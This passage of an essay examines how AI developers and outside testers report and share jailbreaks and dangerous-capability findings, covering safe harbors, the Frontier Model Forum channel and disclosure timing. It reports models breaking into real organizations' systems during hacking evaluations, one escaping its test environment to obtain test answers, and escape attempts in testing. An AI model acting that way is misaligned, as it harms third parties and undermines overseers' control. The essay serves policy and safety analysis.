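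Anthropic accepts some jailbreaks from people who didn't discover them. In May 2025, it began taking reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people had seen on social media and other public forums (Anthropic, 2025). The company can therefore learn of a jailbreak whose discoverer has no interest in a bounty, and the first person to report a jailbreak may not be the one who discovered it.

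### Legal protection and shared reporting

People who test models without joining a private program risk breaking the developer's terms of service when they try to get forbidden answers, even if they intend to report the problem. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws. According to a talk on a similar proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, researchers also fear hurting their chances of a job at these companies.

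Such fears could delay or prevent a report, and a larger reward for the first finder wouldn't necessarily help. If Ada thinks there is a 10% chance that reporting a jailbreak will cost her an account or a job prospect worth $30,000 to her, the expected cost of reporting is $3,000. A $50,000 prize for a universal jailbreak would cover that, but a $1,000 payment for a partial result wouldn't, so legal risk discourages partial reports more than complete ones.

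The proposed remedy is a safe harbor, a promise by the developer not to punish good-faith research done under clear rules. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection and urged policymakers to make such protection a top priority. The developers' private programs permit testing, but only by people the developers choose. The talk argues that this leaves some groups of researchers underrepresented.

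In January 2026, HackerOne launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that companies can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). It already had a version for security research. A company that adopts the new one agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized and not to take legal action over it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The company also grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports researchers if someone else makes a claim against them.

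HackerOne's promise builds on a US government policy for software. In 2022 the Department of Justice said it would no longer seek criminal charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. Developers can choose whether to adopt HackerOne's promise, so researchers can't assume that the developer of a particular model has done so.

One objection is that a developer can't easily tell an honest tester from an attacker, since both try to get the same forbidden answers. Anthropic had some trouble even with people it had vetted. Cunningham and colleagues left out users whose requests the classifiers rarely blocked, because those users might have joined for reasons other than testing. Anthropic also replaced free credits with access to a dedicated test model, partly to prevent misuse. A safe harbor for the general public would need rules about which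 questions people may ask and what they may do with the answers.

HackerOne's promise also covers only the systems of the company that adopts it. A tester whose jailbreak works on models from three developers would need all three to offer protection, and would have to report the jailbreak to each one under separate terms. A shared reporting channel could send one report to every affected developer and record who reported first, so that the tester kept any claim to a reward.

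The main danger of a shared reporting channel is a leak, since more people would see each jailbreak while it still worked. The channel could reduce this risk by first sending only the test results and a list of the affected models, then giving the prompt to security staff at the companies that make them. The companies would also have to agree on who pays the tester. If each waited for another to pay, a report that helped three developers could earn the tester less than a private report to one.

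## What is known about AI developers sharing findings with each other

The Frontier Model Forum runs a channel for large AI developers to share their own findings, but not reports from outside testers. It announced the agreement behind the channel on March 28, 2025. Other evidence of how competing developers treat each other comes from a few episodes since 2024, most of which became known because a company chose to announce them.

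### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The agreement covers only the Forum's six members, so other developers, such as Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, receive nothing through it. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members can share:

- vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks and ways of tampering with a model's training data;
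- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal or manipulate a model;
- "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act without human control.

The Forum deliberately limits the channel to risks to national security and public safety, so a prompt that only makes a chatbot rude would presumably not belong there. Jailbreaks and dangerous-capability findings both qualify, and the Forum doesn't say that a finding has to be complete. A developer could share a partial jailbreak, such as a magician scene that works on eight tricks out of fifty, if the tricks were dangerous enough.

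Sharing is voluntary. The Forum describes an agreement that enables members to share, and it mentions no duty to do so.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, including strengthening safeguards, designing safety tests, and looking for the same weakness in the member's own systems. A member may also create training data to close a known safety gap. It could therefore use the magician scene to train its model to refuse it, but not to improve the model's storytelling.

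This restriction is meant to let a developer share findings without helping competitors build better products. It should work fairly well for jailbreaks but less well for capability findings, which can reveal that a developer is ahead. Competitors are allowed to use the warning only to improve their safeguards, but their managers cannot easily forget it when they choose launch dates.

The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It also acknowledges that people will share less if they fear a competitive disadvantage. It has not said publicly which employees may see a finding, whether a member can share it with only some other members, or what happens to a member that misuses it. A developer with an unfixed jailbreak would want to know all of this, because the risk of a leak could determine whether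 it shares the finding.

### What the members have shared

On February 16, 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported in its *Progress Update* that members had successfully used the channel to share security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" (collections of jailbreaks) and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. In May, the Forum added that the first year had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

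Competing developers give each other jailbreaks without being paid for them, contrary to what the simplest models of rivalry predict. Repeated dealings or a shared fear of disaster could explain this. How promptly they share is less clear. A collection might contain jailbreaks from last week, or 200 that the developer fixed a year ago. I would guess the older ones are more common, because sharing them is less risky for the developer, but nothing the Forum has published settles this.

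The evidence on capability findings is weaker still. The Forum says members shared the information the agreement covers, which includes capabilities of concern, but none of its examples is a capability finding.

The Forum has not published how many findings have been shared, how many members contributed, or how long after discovery the findings were shared. It has announced no time limit and no reward for the member that shares first, so the channel can't be used to test how a first-finder reward would affect competing developers.

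Some of the Forum's work under the agreement looks more like joint research than warnings. Members have developed guidance and test data for "dual-use prompts", questions that both a scientist and an attacker might ask. The Forum also plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of advanced models. That would protect more users, but each additional company would add some risk of a leak, which might make members slower to share a jailbreak that still works.

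### Warnings before publication

Developers were warning each other before the agreement existed. In April 2024, Anthropic published research on a jailbreak that worked on its own and other companies' models, after telling other developers about it in confidence. The Forum later arranged for researchers at other companies to hear about several jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing, and about OpenAI's reports on people misusing its models.

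These warnings are the closest parallel among AI developers to coordinated vulnerability disclosure in software. The planned publication date acts as a deadline for both the finder and the companies that must act, because a warning is useless if it arrives after the paper is published.

However, a developer that is about to publish gives up very little by warning its competitors. If it plans to publish a jailbreak in six weeks, telling them today means losing only six weeks of secrecy, while telling them about a finding it never meant to publish means losing the secret permanently. Advance warnings are therefore weak evidence about how developers share unfinished jailbreaks, which researchers seldom publish, or capability findings that a developer considers too dangerous to publish. It is also unclear how long the notice was in 2024 and how much time passed between the discovery and the first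 warning.

### Testing each other's models

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's already released models. One lesson VentureBeat drew for businesses was that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had resisted misuse better than other models.

A developer that finds a weakness in a competitor's model is in much the same position as an outside bug hunter, except that it might welcome the competitor's embarrassment. In this case both companies were exposed in the same way, so each had a reason to treat the other fairly.

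Either company could have tested the other's released models anyway, as a paying customer, and the exercise gave neither early information about an unreleased model's abilities. Because the two companies had agreed in advance to exchange results, the exercise also can't show whether either would have shared a finding without being asked.

### One testing fault and four developers

The most detailed record of a finding moving between developers comes from an accident during security testing. Irregular, a security company, tests the hacking skills of several developers' models with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve secret text. The test machines should have had no internet access, but in the spring of 2026 some of them did, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organizations' systems.

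Most accounts date the break-ins to May, although Anthropic's earliest was in April. They came to light in July because of an unrelated disclosure. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from one of its test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to a test.

Anthropic began reviewing records of 141,006 test runs on July 23 to check whether its models had done anything similar, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day, staff had found six runs, involving three outside organizations, in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI about a break-in by one of OpenAI's models and mentioned related incidents at other developers, according to an August 4 statement by OpenAI (2026).

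OpenAI's disclosure led to a discovery at a competitor within three days, and five days later OpenAI learned of a problem with its own tests. The information traveled quickly, but it did so through a public announcement and a shared supplier. Neither company's statement mentions the Forum, so it is unclear whether the Forum's channel played any part.

In Gordon and colleagues' model, a firm does less security work of its own after hearing of a competitor's finding. In this episode, Anthropic did more, because it learned from OpenAI's disclosure where to look. Only about one run in 23,500 was affected, so staff reading 1,000 runs at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of seeing one of the six affected runs.

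*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed all four companies' break-ins had the same underlying cause. But the companies announced them separately.

| | When it learned of the break-ins | When it went public | Gap | Reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | July 24, from its own review | July 30 | 6 days | None given, but it urged other developers to do similar reviews |
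| **OpenAI** | July 29, from Irregular | August 4 | 6 days | None given |
| **Meta** | Late July, from Irregular | August 5 | About a week | None given, but a news report came first |
| **Google** | Late July, from Irregular | September 18 | About seven weeks | It felt that public disclosure was not required |

Meta's announcement may not have been entirely voluntary. The News reports that the news site The Information, citing sources, had described the break-in earlier the same day. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) carries a statement in which Meta said that its model had exploited a flaw in another organization's service much as other companies' models had. Being third let Meta present the incident as part of a known problem.

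The disclosure did not spare Meta political attention. In a letter that month, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote that it raised fundamental questions about Meta's safeguards and its monitoring of its models. A company that said nothing would not have received such a letter, and other developers deciding whether to disclose will have noticed this.

In a separate case that summer, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave models internet access for a test that began on July 25, and some of them went beyond what it had authorized. The institute noticed on July 28, told OpenAI on August 3, and published its account the next day. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 was also involved. Because the institute published its own report, the timing didn't depend on either developer.

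### Why Google waited

Google did not confirm that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems until The Wall Street Journal contacted it, according to 凤凰网's *Gemini入侵三家公司，谷歌为何数月后才披露？* (2026), a Chinese account of the Journal's story. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports Google's view that the incidents did not require public disclosure. In a statement quoted by Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that the incidents had caused no damage and that it didn't regard them as misalignment, meaning a model acting against its makers' intentions. Gemini had stopped each time it detected that it was inside a real company's systems.

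Google also compared Gemini to ethical hackers who find flaws through bug bounties. The comparison is weak because these three companies had not invited anyone to attack them, as a company with a bounty does. Google did make sure the companies knew about the break-ins, which was the most urgent step.

There is a reasonable case for Google's public silence. Irregular already knew about the fault, and Anthropic and OpenAI had described it by August 4, so a statement from Google that month would have helped other developers less than Anthropic's did in July.

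Anthropic reported that its newest model stopped once it recognized a real target, while an older one carried on. Anthropic thought this might mean that more advanced models behave better, but warned against concluding much from three incidents. Google had three more incidents, which it kept from the public for seven weeks. The model stopped in all three. These were partial results in the sense used here, because they were too little to prove anything alone but worth adding to what others had found.

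Accounts differ on how long Google knew. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Irregular as saying that it notified the developers involved in late July. 凤凰网 reports that Google was notified in May, which would make the delay about four months. Late July is more likely, because Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open internet connection until the July review.

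None of this measures how promptly Google would share a jailbreak. The fault was in a supplier's test environment, not in a model's safeguards, and the delay was in telling the public. Google may have told its competitors privately in July. It also had no prize to win by waiting. The case does show how much a developer's judgment of what is worth disclosing can affect the timing when disclosure isn't required. Three companies disclosed the same kind of incident about a week after learning of it, while the fourth took seven weeks and did so only after a newspaper called.

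### Telling the government but not the public

A developer could also tell the government about a capability finding without telling anyone else, including competitors. The Frontier Model Forum describes voluntary briefings in which a developer tells an agency about a new capability or early results from its own tests. These briefings can include partial results.

Suppose a developer's model found a weakness in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. This would also be a capability finding, because it would show what the model can do. The developer would have a stronger case for withholding the details from the public than in most of the cases above, because the same cryptography can protect millions of systems and replacing it can take years. Publishing an attack could therefore do harm long before everyone had a fix.

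Secrecy would probably delay misuse for only a limited time, because another developer's model might soon find the same weakness. The delay would help most if the maintainers of the affected systems could use it to prepare. Telling competitors privately could also help, since a developer that doesn't know about the weakness can't stop its own models from helping people exploit it.

### Plans for closer cooperation

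On September 15, 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind about joint safety work for several weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just published an essay urging restraint in developing the most advanced models. Lehane also said OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). His statement weakens the argument that antitrust law prevents developers from sharing, at least for OpenAI.

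Google was discussing joint safety work with two competitors that had already disclosed their break-ins, but it had not yet gone public about the Gemini break-ins. It is not known whether Google had told them about the Gemini break-ins privately.

A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would remove some of the remaining legal doubt. It would give AI companies a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI systems, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. Its supporters had reportedly attached it to the annual defense bill, but Congress looked unlikely to pass any such measure by the end of the year. The exemption would allow developers to share findings but not require them to.

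The three companies are also planning a standards body for AI safety. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they want to set it up without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They have not publicly promised that it will speed up the sharing of findings. It could do so by setting a standard for how soon a developer warns the others, but the companies would have to agree on which event the time is counted from and how much evidence a warning needs.

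OpenAI has come closest to promising faster reporting. In its August statement, it said it would review how outside testers notify it of incidents and establish clearer procedures. This might help testers reach OpenAI sooner, but it wouldn't speed up OpenAI's reports to Anthropic. OpenAI has also been working on a new framework for reporting incidents. According to 凤凰网, Kai Chen, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, told the Journal that a finding can be worth sharing even if it has caused no harm and doesn't point to a wider pattern. Chen clearly endorsed sharing partial results but gave no time limit.

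### Sharing gets announced and withholding doesn't

The public record is a poor guide to how often developers withhold findings, because companies tend to announce when they have shared something but rarely when they haven't. For example, if the Forum's members made 200 relevant findings in a year, the Forum could truthfully report that members had successfully shared jailbreaks and other findings whether they had shared 180 of them or only ten.

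Measured delays would also be misleadingly short, because slow cases take longer to appear in the record. If developers made ten findings a month and shared half of them after one month and the other half after a year, the record at the end of the first year would contain about 55 findings, all shared within a month. The true average delay would be six and a half months. After two years, the recorded average would be 4.8 months. Findings that developers never share would not appear at all.

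*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on August 7 that the company had declined to say whether the fault had affected any other clients. Irregular later said that by August 7 it had already notified all the developers concerned. Only three companies' cases were public at the time, and each company had disclosed within about a week, so anyone judging from those cases would have concluded that developers were prompt. Google's case became public six weeks later.

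The four companies' disclosures add up to eight organizations broken into, but the true total could be lower. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each attacked a real target that shared its name with a fictional company, and it may have been the same one. Irregular gave no total in its August account and argued that break-ins from a single test scenario were not really separate incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

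Far more incidents have not been made public. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had done something an evaluator might consider problematic. Some of these are failed attempts to get around a safeguard, and some come from tests designed to provoke bad behavior, so they should not all be counted as withheld findings. In one such set of tests, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, which would be 1,500 attempts in 100,000 runs. Competitors would not want a separate warning about each attempt. But outsiders can't tell which cases a developer has set aside as trivial and which it is withholding.

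The record can also understate how much developers share. The Forum's channel is confidential, so a developer could warn the other five members about a jailbreak on the day it found it without the public ever knowing. A lack of announcements is therefore weak evidence that developers withhold findings.

The Forum could publish better evidence without revealing any prompts. Every quarter, it could report how many findings members shared, how many members contributed, and the median time from discovery to sharing. It would first need to define discovery. Anthropic's records contained evidence of a break-in from April, but staff found it on July 24 and the company went public on July 30. Anthropic disclosed the break-in six days after staff found the evidence, which was at least three months after the break-in itself. Measuring only from when staff notice something would let a developer report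 short times even if it did little to look for problems.

Such statistics would still leave out the findings that members never share, which someone outside would have to look for in the members' own records. Anthropic said in July that it was talking with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, about an independent review of its break-ins that would include access to all the transcripts. A reviewer with similar access to a developer's jailbreak and capability tests could sample serious findings and check when, if ever, the developer told anyone else.
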